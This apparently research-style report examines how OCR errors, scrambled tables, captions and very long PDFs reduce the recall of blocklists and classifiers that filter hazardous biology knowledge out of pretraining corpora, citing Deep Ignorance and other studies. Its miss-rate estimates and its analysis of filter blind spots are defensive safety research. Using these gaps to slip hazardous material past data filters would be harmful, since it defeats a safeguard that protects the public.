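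Within a document, several errors often fall in the same word, so more words stay intact than the formula predicts. Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues (2026) simulated OCR noise at levels based on real datasets in *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*. They set 10% of words wrong at a character error rate of 2.5%, and 20% at a rate of 5%. If errors were independent, about 12% and 23% of five-letter words would be wrong at those rates.

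The difference is larger for a two-word term. At a 2.5% character error rate, the character formula gives "alcohol fermentation" a 60% chance of being read correctly. If each word has a 90% chance of being read correctly, the chance for the whole term is 81%. The true value is probably between the two, because a long word has more letters to misread than an average one.

Technical terms may also be harder to read than ordinary words. Codes such as "s100a8" mix letters with digits, and confusions between the two made up 23.9% of the errors in the study of similar characters. Special characters accounted for another 17.1%, which is a problem for terms with Greek letters. Work cited in *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (2026) found that errors in names can impair keyword search even when the overall character and word error rates are low.

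Vision-language models can make errors that are harder to detect. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) compared seven OCR systems on text in 16 languages. When a general vision-language model misread a letter, it produced another real word far more often than chance would predict, while the older type of system did so at close to the chance rate. For example, EasyOCR, one of the older systems, read "by" as "bv", while a vision-language model read "had" as "has". Both kinds of error make an exact search miss the word, but a spell checker can find only the first. If vision-language models also prefer common words to rare ones, as their reliance on context suggests, they would misread specialist vocabulary most often.

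### Measured damage in scanned collections

The most useful figures come from a collection of about 3.1 billion words of Polish printed between 1800 and 1918, mostly in periodicals. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, searched it for words that looked damaged, such as those with a symbol or a capital letter in the middle. The search flagged 1.83% of the words in the scanned text and 0.26% of the words in clean, transcribed literature, so Kocur estimated the true rate of visible damage as the difference, 1.57%.

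The median rate per document was 1.59%, but a tenth of the documents exceeded 3.30% and the worst reached 20.89%. These figures undercount the errors because the search misses wrong words that look normal. The cleaning software had also removed about a tenth of the printed lines beforehand, mostly those with few alphabetic words.

Kocur then tried to correct 20 short passages by hand and was able to correct 11. Those 11 had a word error rate of 4.71%, about three times the rate of visible damage, though the sample is small. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) reports 2,698 wrong words, or 3.22%, in a 1907 book on British birds.

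The next table shows the chance, at each of these rates, that a blocklist misses a document containing a two-word term three times. The calculation assumes that recognition errors affect each word independently.

| Text | Words wrong | Chance of a miss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish scans, median document | 1.59% | 0.3% | Kocur |
| Book on British birds | 3.22% | 1.2% | *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* |
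| Polish scans, legible passages corrected by hand | 4.71% | 2.4% | Kocur |
| Lighter simulated noise | 10% | 9.5% | Amalvy and colleagues |
| Polish scans, worst document | 20.89% | 32% | Kocur |

These estimates are much lower than the 33% from the character formula, except for the worst document. They suggest that a blocklist would still catch most scanned papers of ordinary quality. The risk for scientific papers could be higher, since the word error rates include many short, common words that are easy to recognize, and neither collection resembles modern laboratory papers.

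The table also leaves out the nine passages that Kocur could not correct. In these, the software had merged two columns, brought in fragments of other articles or lost text. A blocklist cannot match terms in the lost text. Merged columns do less harm to a blocklist than to a reader, because a keyword search ignores sentence order. A term printed on one line usually survives, but a phrase split across two lines does not. In a column about 50 characters wide, that would affect roughly four in ten occurrences of a 20-character phrase.

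### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to convert the text and the blocklist to the same standard form before comparing them. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, can represent é either as one code or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen, but a plain search treats them as different. Unicode normalisation converts both to one form. A stronger version, NFKC, also separates joined letters such as "ﬂ" and turns "CO₂" into "CO2".

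NFKC would also turn "10⁶" into "106", so a developer should apply it only to a temporary copy used for matching and train on the original. No standard Unicode normalization form merges characters that merely look alike, such as the Greek β and the German ß, so these need a separate rule.

The filter can easily ignore capital letters and extra spaces. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that standardised special characters and spaces before searching for 795 cybersecurity keywords. It still missed text in other languages because its keywords were in English.

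Rejoining words split at the end of a line also takes little compute, and Kocur's cleaning software does it automatically. But some hyphens belong to the word. If "gluten-free" breaks after its hyphen, simple rejoining produces "glutenfree", which no longer matches the list. Searching for both forms solves this.

A broader method removes every space and hyphen from both the text and the terms, so that "sour dough" matches "sourdough". But it also creates matches across word boundaries. For example, "dry edge" becomes "dryedge", which contains "rye". Amalvy and colleagues instead split and merged words only where two versions of a text disagreed. This worked very well for split and joined words but did little for misread letters. They also used a language model to guess missing words, which helped more generally but could take up to an hour per novel, far too slow for a pretraining corpus.

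Approximate matching can catch misread terms by accepting strings that differ from a listed term by a small number of edits, where an edit is one added, missing or changed character. With 2.4% of characters wrong, allowing one edit raises the chance of matching a 20-character term from 62% to 92%. For a document with three occurrences, the chance of missing it falls from 33% to about 2%.

One way to catch misrecognized terms is to add every one-edit variant to the blocklist, meaning every string made by inserting, deleting or replacing one character. A 20-character term has about 1,000 such variants using only the 26 letters, so 6,178 terms of that length would produce more than 6 million strings. Software can search for that many at once, but allowing two edits would produce billions of strings and require a different method.

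The main drawback of approximate matching is false positives, especially for short terms. "Yeast" is one edit from "beast" and "feast", but few strings in normal text are one edit from a given 20-character phrase, so it would be sensible to allow edits only in long terms. Short codes such as "s100a8" need exact matching or a short list of likely misreadings, since changing one digit may produce the name of a different protein.

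Biologists have long used approximate matching to find species names in databases and scanned books. *A survey of biodiversity informatics* (2018) reports that plain edit-distance matching produced many false alarms, while Taxamatch, a method designed for scientific names, found close to 100% of the errors. The Biodiversity Heritage Library's *How are scientific names identified throughout the BHL corpus?* cautions that the library's search may still miss names visible on the page because most of its OCR text is uncorrected. Approximate matching is harder for a hazard blocklist, because its mix of species names, methods, reagents and codes has no common structure.

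Developers could instead compile a list of the misreadings that actually occur. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), a study of 19th-century American newspapers, used software to find words similar to its keywords and human reviewers to decide which were OCR errors. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each of ten candidates per term, checking the full blocklist would take about 170 hours. That is manageable, and the resulting list should produce fewer false positives than accepting every possible edit. But developers would need to update the list whenever they changed OCR software, because different systems make different errors.

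Another option is to require only one match in documents with poor text. In the three-occurrence example, this reduces the chance of a miss from 33% to about 6%. Langlais and colleagues built a 400-million-parameter model that marks likely OCR errors. It could identify such documents, but it has to process every token and is slow on very large corpora.

False positives from any of these methods do less harm in a two-stage filter, where a blocklist match sends a document to the classifier instead of removing it. If the classifier can judge damaged text correctly, a false positive mainly adds computation.

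## How recognition errors affect trained classifiers

A classifier uses all the words in a passage, so a single misread term affects it less than it affects a blocklist. In most published tests of text classification, ordinary levels of OCR damage reduced performance only slightly, but those tests used broad topics with plenty of distinctive vocabulary. Hazard filters have to detect much rarer and more technical documents. No published study appears to measure how a hazard filter's recall changes as the OCR error rate rises.

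### How a misread word changes the score

Most current classifiers split text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one takes several. A recognition error can change the split. For example, "fermentation" might be a single token, but "ferrnentation" might become "fer", "rn" and "entation". The classifier has learned from its training examples what "fermentation" suggests about a document, but those examples probably never contained these three tokens in a row.

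*TokSuite* (2025) compared tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces, and found that those that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to recognition errors than those that use smaller pieces. Technical terms are often split already, so an error may leave some pieces unchanged. This gives rare terms some protection, but the classifier has also seen fewer examples of them.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that replacing random characters changed the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting random words at the same rate. Part of this difference arises because one rate counts characters and the other counts words. Replacing 1% of characters damages about 5% of five-letter words.

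They also tested nine models that judge how similar two sentences are. The models' agreement with human ratings fell roughly as e^(−*kε*), where *ε* is the share of characters or words affected. For characters, *k* ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. The best result on FineBooks implies that 2.4% of characters are wrong, and at that rate the formula gives a 13% to 19% drop in agreement. About 11% of five-letter words would then contain an error. Deleting 11% of the words would reduce agreement by about 16%, so misreading a word seems to do about as much harm as removing it.

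These figures are only a rough guide to how OCR errors would affect a hazard classifier. Real OCR errors cluster more than random ones, and rating similarity requires finer distinctions than recognising a subject. The results also depended heavily on how each model was trained, and ModernBERT, the model behind the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, was not tested.

Unfamiliar tokens may not be the main problem for larger models. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a Chinese exam with the text split into single characters, and the model's score fell only from 77.8% to 74.2%. The characters were all correct, though, which is not true of a misread word.

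The real-word errors of vision-language models cause a different problem. If "rye bread" becomes "rice bread", every token is familiar, but the classifier scores a text that differs from the original. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) points out that most research on the effects of OCR errors covers older systems, and that the effects of these fluent substitutions and additions are still poorly understood.

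### The Deep Ignorance classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to analyse text rather than generate it. It did better than the older models they tried first, BERT and SciBERT, probably because it can process 8,192 tokens at once. The filter splits longer documents into chunks.

The training examples came from three sources.

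| Kind of text | Proxy knowledge | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled documents from the WMDP project, mostly PubMed papers | 15,231 | 59,041 | 74,272 |
| Versions rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 64,376 |
| Web pages labelled by a language model | 6,485 | 53,051 | 59,536 |
| All | 67,517 | 130,667 | 198,184 |

A small Llama model rewrote each proxy paper about three times, so about two-thirds of the proxy examples are model-written. A larger Llama model labelled the web pages.

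None of these additions imitates OCR damage. The rewritten versions have normal spelling, and the web pages came from HTML. Rewriting may even have removed damage, because a language model will probably correct a few extraction errors when it rewrites a paper. The lack of damaged text mattered little for a corpus with hardly any PDF text, but it leaves the classifier untrained for scans.

### What the low threshold can absorb

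OCR damage causes a miss only if it pushes a hazardous document's score below the threshold. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the document is hazardous. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses the document if damage divides those odds by more than nine. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 94, so damage would have to divide the odds by about 850 for the filter to miss the same document.

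In the annealing data, the two-stage filter removed 4.96% of documents at a threshold of 0.0105 but only 2.02% at 0.5, so about 59% of the documents it removed at the lower threshold had scores below 0.5. Many of these were probably harmless, but a damaged hazardous paper with a score of 0.05 would have been among them.

This margin is limited because trained classifiers often give scores very close to 0 or 1, and a paper whose score drops to 0.005 gets through even the 0.0105 threshold. O'Brien and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing that it removed about 5% of their annealing data, which contained few full papers and probably almost no scans. It might remove a very different share of a collection of scans.

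Recognition errors can also raise a score, since garbled English might be as unlike the classifier's training data as the French exercises it wrongly removed. The threshold is so low that a rise from 0.005 to 0.02 is enough to remove a harmless document. A developer could therefore lose many harmless old papers and still miss some hazardous ones.

The low threshold also doesn't help catch papers that the blocklist misses, because they never reach the classifier. If the blocklist catches 90% of damaged hazardous papers and the classifier confirms 90% of those, the filter removes 81% overall.

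Running the classifier on every document, as Chen and colleagues did at Anthropic, avoids this. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier performed 6.92 × 10¹⁹ calculations on the 8.42% of pretraining documents that were flagged. At that rate, classifying every document would take about 2.6% of the computation used to train the model. The true figure is probably lower, since flagged documents are likely to be longer than average.

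### Older experiments on noisy text

Researchers studied noisy text long before hazard filters existed, mostly with simple classifiers based on word counts. *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (Apostolova and Kreek, 2018) summarises two early results. In 2000, Taghva and colleagues found that OCR errors had very little effect on naive Bayes, a method that combines the evidence from individual words. In 2007, Agarwal and colleagues simulated spelling and speech-recognition errors and were surprised to find little or no loss of accuracy even at 40% noise.

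Apostolova and Kreek trained classifiers on noisy documents and tested them on clean ones, the reverse of a hazard filter's situation. The noise consisted of cut-off texts, irrelevant passages and wrong labels, not misread letters. The classifiers did well on the clean documents, which is encouraging for developers with messy training data but does not show how a classifier trained on clean papers would handle scans.

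dpemu's *Text classification*, an example from the documentation of a software library that simulates damaged data, covers that case. It sorts posts from ten newsgroups by subject after adding simulated OCR errors. The table gives the best accuracy of a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, when trained on clean posts and on posts with the same level of damage as the test.

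| Error setting | Trained on clean posts | Trained on damaged posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| 0.14 | 81.2% | 79.9% |
| 0.42 | 67.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.70 | 50.8% | 63.9% |
| 0.98 | 31.7% | 60.4% |

The error setting is a simulator parameter, not a character error rate, so the rows do not correspond to particular scans. With light damage, training on clean posts worked slightly better than training on damaged ones. With heavy damage, the classifier trained on clean posts lost more than half of its accuracy, while the one trained on damaged posts still got 60% right. A classifier trained on clean papers might therefore work on most scans but fail on the worst volumes, where OCR errors are concentrated.

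Two later studies of digitised collections reached different conclusions. *Is your OCR good enough?* (2021) tested several methods, including deep neural networks, on Dutch texts. It found that OCR errors did not generally harm document classification or topic modelling (grouping documents by subject without labelled examples), and that results on OCR text were sometimes better.

van Strien, Beelen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, found more harm. They compared OCR text with human-corrected versions of 30,509 articles, mostly from historical newspapers. They did not test classification, but in topic modelling only 42% of the articles with the best OCR ended up in the same group as their corrected versions, on average. For the articles with the worst OCR, it was 20%. The groups still looked sensible, so a researcher working only with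 the OCR text would not have noticed. They recommend text that is at least 80% correct for this task, and ideally over 90%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In the recent test closest to biological hazard filtering, Hassan, Wong and Woh (*The Signal in the Noise*, 2026) used a classifier based on word frequencies to sort 10,000 titles and abstracts of coronavirus papers into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. Simulated OCR errors lowered the classifier's average F1 score across the three subjects from 0.773 to 0.765, a drop of about 1%.

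However, the simulation rarely damaged the long technical terms that a hazard classifier is likely to depend on. The chance of damaging a word was 0.15 divided by the square root of its length, which is 7.5% for a four-letter word and 3.75% for a sixteen-letter one. In real OCR, longer words are more likely to contain an error because each letter can be misread. If 2.4% of characters are wrong at random, about 9% of four-letter words and 32% of sixteen-letter words contain an error.

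Hassan and colleagues also tried BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, on 103 abstracts extracted from real papers. Correcting the spelling first made no clear difference, and they concluded that BioBERT can already handle minor errors in the text. That is plausible, but they had no error-free versions of the abstracts for comparison, and a sample of 103 is too small to detect a modest fall in recall.

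Large language models can also act as classifiers, and they have trouble with OCR errors in some tasks. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data*, built a set of about 50,000 questions on historical documents in English, French and German. They gave models either the raw OCR text or a corrected version, and the models did poorly on the raw text. In one passage, a man said the sense of his leg was gone. OCR had turned "sense" into "fence", and a 27-billion-parameter model answered that the fence of his leg was gone.

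Recognition errors affect question answering more than classification, because one wrong word can ruin an answer. The same model could probably still classify the passage as being about an injury. A filter that has to find a specific technical method falls between the two, since it needs more detail than the general subject but does not have to reproduce every word.

### Why rare technical categories may be harder

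A classifier can recognise a broad topic despite OCR errors because the evidence is spread over many words. An article about baking bread will mention flour, dough, yeast and ovens, so the subject is still recognisable when a tenth of the words are lost. But if the classifier has to separate sourdough recipes from other bread recipes, and the only difference is one mention of a "starter", an OCR system that misreads one word in ten will make about 10% of the sourdough recipes look like other bread recipes.

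Average accuracy can hide this kind of loss. Suppose a collection of 10,000 papers includes 100 about kombucha. On clean text, a classifier finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 200 other papers, so 97.95% of its decisions are correct. On OCR text, it finds 60 and wrongly flags 150, so 98.1% of its decisions are correct even though recall has fallen from 95% to 60%.

A classifier with too little evidence can fall back on the most common answer, which for a hazard filter is "harmless". Jiang, D'Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction*, found a similar bias even on clean text. Their classifiers identified how two terms in a scientific abstract are related, for example whether a method is used on some data or compared with another method. "Usage" made up half of the examples, and the classifiers often chose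 it by mistake.

Jiang and colleagues then replaced words in the abstracts with real misreadings from a list compiled from digitised books. About 18% of the text was wrong in the lighter version and about 49% in the heavier one. The F-score of their best classifier, based on SciBERT, fell by 10% to 20%, with larger losses in the heavier version. The score for the usage relation fell relatively little. The two rarest relations, comparisons and subtypes, which made up 5.6% and 6.6% of the examples, were among the most sensitive to the errors.

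This is the best available evidence that OCR damage affects rare scientific categories more, but it comes from far noisier text than most scans. Even the lighter version has an error rate close to that of the worst document in the Polish collection described earlier, where the median was about 1.6%. The classifiers also had to judge pairs of terms, which contain much less information than a whole paper.

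The *Deep Ignorance* classifier may be less sensitive to OCR errors than these results suggest, because it removes a broad range of material. Many of the documents it flagged were ordinary medicine and virology, and a virology paper with OCR errors still contains plenty of readable text about virology. A developer who wanted to keep more of that harmless research would need a narrower filter that depends on finer details, and OCR errors would probably make it miss more hazardous documents.

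### Training on simulated noise

A developer can prepare a classifier for scans by adding errors to its training examples and leaving the labels unchanged. Tao and colleagues found that training on noisy text improved their models' accuracy under noise by up to 19%, with no loss on clean text.

An experiment on correcting OCR text shows that the choice of artificial errors in the training text matters. In *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026) worked with documents that mix the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Some letters look identical in both, so OCR software often outputs the wrong one. They trained a model to repair such errors and tested it on 5,204 lines from real scans, varying only the artificial errors.

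When trained on random visual errors, the model raised the scanned text's character error rate from 5.78% to 6.19%. When trained on errors based on look-alike letters, it lowered the rate to 4.91%. A final version reached 3.69%, but it also used training text closer in style to the documents and rejected large edits, so realistic errors explain only part of the improvement. The team also took its mix of error types from the test scans, which may have made the result look better than it would on other scans.

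Testing with artificial errors can be misleading. In the same study, a simple rule-based program restored 99.3% of the look-alike letters in simulated text but only 7.2% in real scans. A hazard classifier could likewise do very well on simulated damage and much worse on scanned papers. However, a classifier does not have to get every letter right, so unrealistic training errors might harm it less than they harmed the correction model.

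Realistic errors can come from text that people have already checked. Langlais and colleagues trained their error-detection model on about 1,000 administrative and historical documents with hand-labelled OCR errors. These errors may not match those in laboratory papers, which have more symbols, codes and Greek letters.

Running real OCR software on page images of the labelled papers would be more direct. If the 74,272 labelled documents in the *Deep Ignorance* training set averaged ten pages each, they would come to about 743,000 pages. Transcribing them would cost less than $75 at the lowest price in van Strien's 2026 test. The developer would need to use the same software that produced the corpus and include faded or crooked pages, because clean images would produce too few errors.

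If the hazardous training examples contain OCR errors, the harmless ones need to contain them too. Otherwise, the classifier could learn to treat the errors as a sign of hazardous content. It would then score well on its own test set but remove old scanned papers on every subject.

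## Tables, figure captions and long documents

Scientific papers put much of their technical detail in tables, figures and captions, where a number's meaning depends on its position on the page. Extraction can misread characters, and it often loses this position too. Papers are also several times as long as web pages, and some classifiers that developers run on PDFs process only the beginning and end of a long document.

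### Detail outside the running text

A paper on bread might say in its methods section that the bakers varied the resting time and oven temperature, but give the values only in a table. A table saves space and makes the conditions easy to compare. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) observes that much of the structured knowledge in scientific publications is in tables. Figures hold some of it too. A caption may name the equipment in a photograph, and a chart may be the only place where a paper gives its measurements.

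A number in a table means little without its row label, column heading and unit, and sometimes a caption or footnote. On the printed page, alignment and ruled lines connect them. A PDF without structure tags stores only the positions of the characters and lines, so the extractor has to reconstruct the grid. Here is a made-up table about bread:

| Flour | First rest (min) | Second rest (min) | Oven (°C) | Salt (%) |
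|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rye | 90 | | 230 | 1.8 |
| Wheat | 60 | 45 | 220 | 2.0 |
| Spelt | 75 | 30 | 210 | 1.9 |

If the units are on a second line of the heading, a parser that joins words at the same height could produce this:

> Flour First rest Second rest Oven Salt (min) (min) (°C) (%) Rye 90 230 1.8 Wheat 60 45 220 2.0 Spelt 75 30 210 19

The units are separated from their headings. The rye dough had no second rest, and because the text omits the empty cell, the values after it have moved one column to the left. The rye now seems to rest a second time for 230 minutes and bake at 1.8 °C. The spelt has also lost a decimal point, so its salt content is ten times too high. Horn and Keuper give a similar example of the errors they often saw, in which 1.12 became 112 and −2.8 became 2.8.

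A classifier trained on prose loses several cues in text extracted from a table. The text has no verbs, so nothing separates an instruction from a result. The numbers are no longer next to their units. The caption, which may be the only text that explains what the table is for, could be several paragraphs away. Words such as "rye", "rest" and "oven" are still enough to identify the subject as baking, but not to tell a workable recipe from a list of failed ones.

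The training data for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier may have included little such text. A language model wrote most of the examples of proxy knowledge, and these probably contained few tables. A blocklist is less affected, but it can still miss a phrase such as "bulk fermentation" if a narrow column splits the heading over two lines and the extractor puts other headings between the two words.

### How well extractors handle tables

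Horn and Keuper took 451 tables from papers posted on arXiv in December 2025, placed them on 100 synthetic pages and ran 21 extraction programs on them. They had the LaTeX source of every table, so they knew what each one should contain. A language model scored each result from 0 to 10 on whether it preserved the values, the headings and the links between them. On 518 tables that three people had also rated, the model's scores had a 0.93 correlation with the human ratings, compared with 0.70 for the best of the older measures, which compare strings and cell positions.

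The next table gives the average scores of six of the programs.

| Program | All tables | Simple tables | Complex tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.55 | 9.58 | 9.49 |
| LightOnOCR-2 | 9.08 | 9.41 | 8.91 |
| MinerU 2.5 | 6.49 | 7.07 | 6.35 |
| PyMuPDF4LLM | 5.25 | 6.78 | 3.91 |
| olmOCR 2 | 4.05 | 4.64 | 3.68 |
| GROBID | 2.10 | 2.27 | 2.09 |

PyMuPDF4LLM and GROBID run without a GPU, which makes them practical for very large collections, but they handle tables badly. olmOCR 2 has a low average because it often left tables out altogether, though the tables it did extract were nearly perfect. Omitted tables are harmless for hazard filtering because they never enter the corpus, but the contents of scrambled tables do enter it, in a form that the filter may not detect.

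Olmo 3's PDF text came from earlier versions of olmOCR, so it may lack many tables too. But the test pages had 4.5 tables each on average, far more than an ordinary page of a paper, and the crowding may have caused some of the omissions. The test also had no scans, and most programs would probably do worse on those.

*Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) also reports low scores for the older tools, although it puts GROBID ahead of PyMuPDF. On PubTables, a collection of tables from biomedical papers, Docling had an F1 score of 0.86 for table contents, GROBID 0.51 and PyMuPDF 0.29. On tables from arXiv papers, the scores were 0.72, 0.31 and 0.19.

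FinePDFs benefits little from Docling's high score because Hugging Face, to save time, ran only Docling's layout model to locate the tables and used PyMuPDF4LLM to extract their contents. Many of the extracted tables had misaligned columns or no headings.

### Captions and chart labels

Captions are ordinary sentences, so their words are easy to extract, but it is harder to keep them with the table or figure they describe. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes software that interprets tables of statistics. The tool the software uses for PDFs cannot extract captions or footnotes, which severely limits the interpretation because the meaning of the numbers often depends on them. A hazard classifier has the same problem when a table ends up far from its caption, which is especially likely in manuscripts that list all the captions at the end.

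If plotting software drew a chart, the text layer may contain the chart's labels, and a parser copies them without the lines and bars that gave them meaning. A chart of rising dough might become "0 20 40 60 80 100 Time (min) Rye Spelt". Hugging Face found many such strings of letters, axis values and stray numbers in its extracted text.

A vision-language model may describe a chart without extracting any of its data. Doulcet and colleagues compared 44 systems on 1,025 charts, and several did this at their default settings. Scores ranged from 1.2 to 92.6 out of 100. LlamaIndex, which built the benchmark, also sells the top-scoring system. A description such as "dough volume rises over time" is easier for a classifier to handle than a row of loose numbers, but it omits the measurements, which are most of what a chart adds to a protocol.

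### What corpus builders do with tables and figures

Hugging Face tested four ways of handling the tables in FinePDFs: leaving them as extracted, cleaning the broken ones, removing the broken ones, and removing all of them. It trained a small model on each version and compared the models' scores on standard tests. Removing every table gave the best result, but only two of the tests required a model to understand tables, so the scores could hardly show what the model had lost. The team therefore chose the second-best option, cleaning the broken tables and keeping the rest.

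The team filtered text inside figures by the share of characters that are letters. It tried several thresholds, which gave similar results, and settled on 0.8. The string "Dough temperature (°C) 20 22 24 26 28 30" has 17 letters among its 40 characters, or 43%, so this rule deletes it. The rule also deletes useful labels such as "Starter fed at 24 °C", which has 13 letters among its 20 characters, or 65%. Short labels with quantities are among the most informative text in a technical figure, and they are the most likely to fail this test.

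Tables also confused the program that identified each document's language. The team solved this by temporarily removing the tables and skipping pages full of symbols, then identifying the language from the remaining text. This works because a document's prose and tables are nearly always in the same language. The same shortcut would be a mistake in a hazard filter, because the filter could approve a document based on its prose alone, and the unchecked tables would then go back into the training text.

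For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used stricter rules, dropping any document that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Together with a final language check, these rules removed 27% of the PDFs that had passed the earlier steps. The paper does not report how many documents each rule removed.

These quality rules also remove technical content by accident. A handbook of food composition would fail the table rule, and so might the data supplement to a baking study. The rule removes the whole document, including any prose instructions. A paper that gives a complete recipe in one half-page table passes, because the table is a small part of the document. The rules probably keep some hazardous material out of the corpus, but a developer cannot rely on them to do so, because they test a document's format, not its subject.

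Quality rules differ between sources as well. For web pages, Olmo 3's developers deleted lines with too many digits, so a paper published as a web page could lose rows of its tables and keep its prose. peS2o has no tables. Anyone who measures the effect of a hazard filter therefore needs to apply the same quality rules to the unfiltered corpus. Otherwise, they may credit the filter with removing knowledge that was lost when a quality rule deleted table data.

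### How long the documents are

The PDFs in Olmo 3's main training stage averaged about 9,600 tokens each, and the web pages about 1,430. The *Deep Ignorance* pretraining documents were shorter still, at about 1,220 tokens.

A minority of long documents holds most of the PDF text. Ettinger and colleagues report that 22.3 million of their PDFs, or 22% of the collection, are longer than about 8,000 tokens and together hold 66% of its tokens. The 4.5 million PDFs longer than about 32,000 tokens average about 84,000 tokens each and hold 39% of the text. A filter that works well on short documents but poorly on long ones could judge most documents correctly and still misjudge much of the text.

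Most files in FinePDFs are fairly short, with a median of about 5,300 characters, or some 1,300 tokens at four characters per token. But one document in twenty has more than about 68,000 characters. In the other corpora that Hugging Face examined, the longest twentieth starts at 11,000 to 13,000 characters.

### Filters that process only part of a document

Running a classifier on whole documents takes a lot of compute, so developers often use only part of each one. The classifiers that Hugging Face built to detect spam and educational value scored the first 2,048 tokens. If a document had more than 10,000 characters, they also scored the last 2,048 tokens and kept the higher score. Olmo 3's privacy checks used even less text, with one model checking the first page for personal details and another using the first 5,000 characters to classify the document by type.

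The next table shows how much of a document each method covers, assuming four characters per token.

| Document | Length in tokens | First and last 2,048 tokens | First 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median document in FinePDFs | 1,300 | 100% | 94% |
| Average PDF in Olmo 3 | 9,600 | 43% | 13% |
| FinePDFs document at the 95th percentile | 17,000 | 24% | 7% |
| Average Olmo 3 PDF above 32,000 tokens | 84,000 | 5% | 1.5% |

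Partial reading suits these developers' purposes, because a spam file is usually recognisable from its first page and a bank statement from its heading. Neither developer used the method to look for hazards.

A hazard filter that uses only the first and last 2,048 tokens of a document would still catch many papers, because the title and abstract usually reveal the subject. It would do worse on documents whose beginning and end are harmless, such as a thesis on the history of baking with one chapter of detailed recipes, or a volume of conference papers whose first 2,048 tokens might contain only the table of contents. Even in an ordinary paper, the methods section is often in the middle, and the last 2,048 tokens may all be references. If a short passage is equally likely to be anywhere in an average Olmo 3 PDF, the filter has about a 57% chance of missing it entirely.

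Damaged text can reduce the coverage further, because numbers and garbled words take more tokens per character than clean prose. At 2.5 characters per token, a file of 9,900 characters has 3,960 tokens. It has too few characters for the second reading, so the classifier would process only the first 52% of it.

### Scoring every chunk

O'Brien and colleagues avoided this gap by scoring every 8,192-token chunk of a document and flagging the document if any chunk scored above their threshold. An average Olmo 3 PDF would need two chunks, and an 84,000-token document would need 11.

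This method should find an isolated passage far more often than a method that skips the middle of the document. It also has several chances to catch a document with more than one hazardous chunk. If the classifier has an 80% chance of catching each hazardous chunk, independently of the others, it catches a document with three of them 99.2% of the time.

But harmless documents also get several chances to be flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability *f*, and errors in different chunks are independent, the probability that at least one chunk is flagged in a harmless document with *m* chunks is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

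| Chunks in the document | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 11 | 1.1% | 10.5% | 43% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |

A false-positive rate that is acceptable for web pages could therefore remove nearly half of the long documents in a PDF collection. Each false positive also discards more text, since one 84,000-token document contains as many tokens as 59 average web pages.

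The true rates are probably lower than the formula's, because errors within a document tend to be correlated. If the classifier wrongly flags one chapter of a harmless virology textbook, it will probably flag the others too, and the extra flags have no further effect. The formula fits better when the errors come from passing remarks. The removed Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament had only one sentence about COVID-19, and a long report from 2020 or 2021 on any subject is likely to contain several such sentences.

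The blocklist has a similar problem because it flags any document with at least two matches, regardless of length. Suppose listed terms appear by chance once in every 20,000 tokens of harmless text. The chance of two or more matches would be 0.2% for an average Olmo 3 web page, 8% for an average PDF and 92% for a document of 84,000 tokens. A developer could correct for this by requiring both matches to be within the same few thousand tokens.

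Correcting the classifier involves a harder trade-off. Keeping the false-positive rate for an 11-chunk document at 5% requires a rate of about 0.5% per chunk. Reaching that rate means raising the threshold, which makes the filter more likely to miss a short hazardous passage. A developer could instead keep the low threshold and have a larger model check the flagged chunks, or remove only those chunks and keep the rest of the document.

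Chunk size also matters. A 100-token passage makes up only 1.2% of an 8,192-token chunk, so the harmless text around it may hide it. The passage would stand out more in a 512-token chunk, but an average Olmo 3 PDF would then have 19 chunks. With a 1% error rate per chunk, the formula gives a 17% chance of wrongly flagging the document. Smaller chunks are also more likely to separate a table from its caption, although overlapping them would reduce this risk but require more computation.

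### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Token-level filtering judges each token separately. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related subjects such as biology. One reason to filter individual tokens is that models can learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

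The two versions tested were loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model still processes the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the original. Removal gives better protection but leaves gaps in the text.

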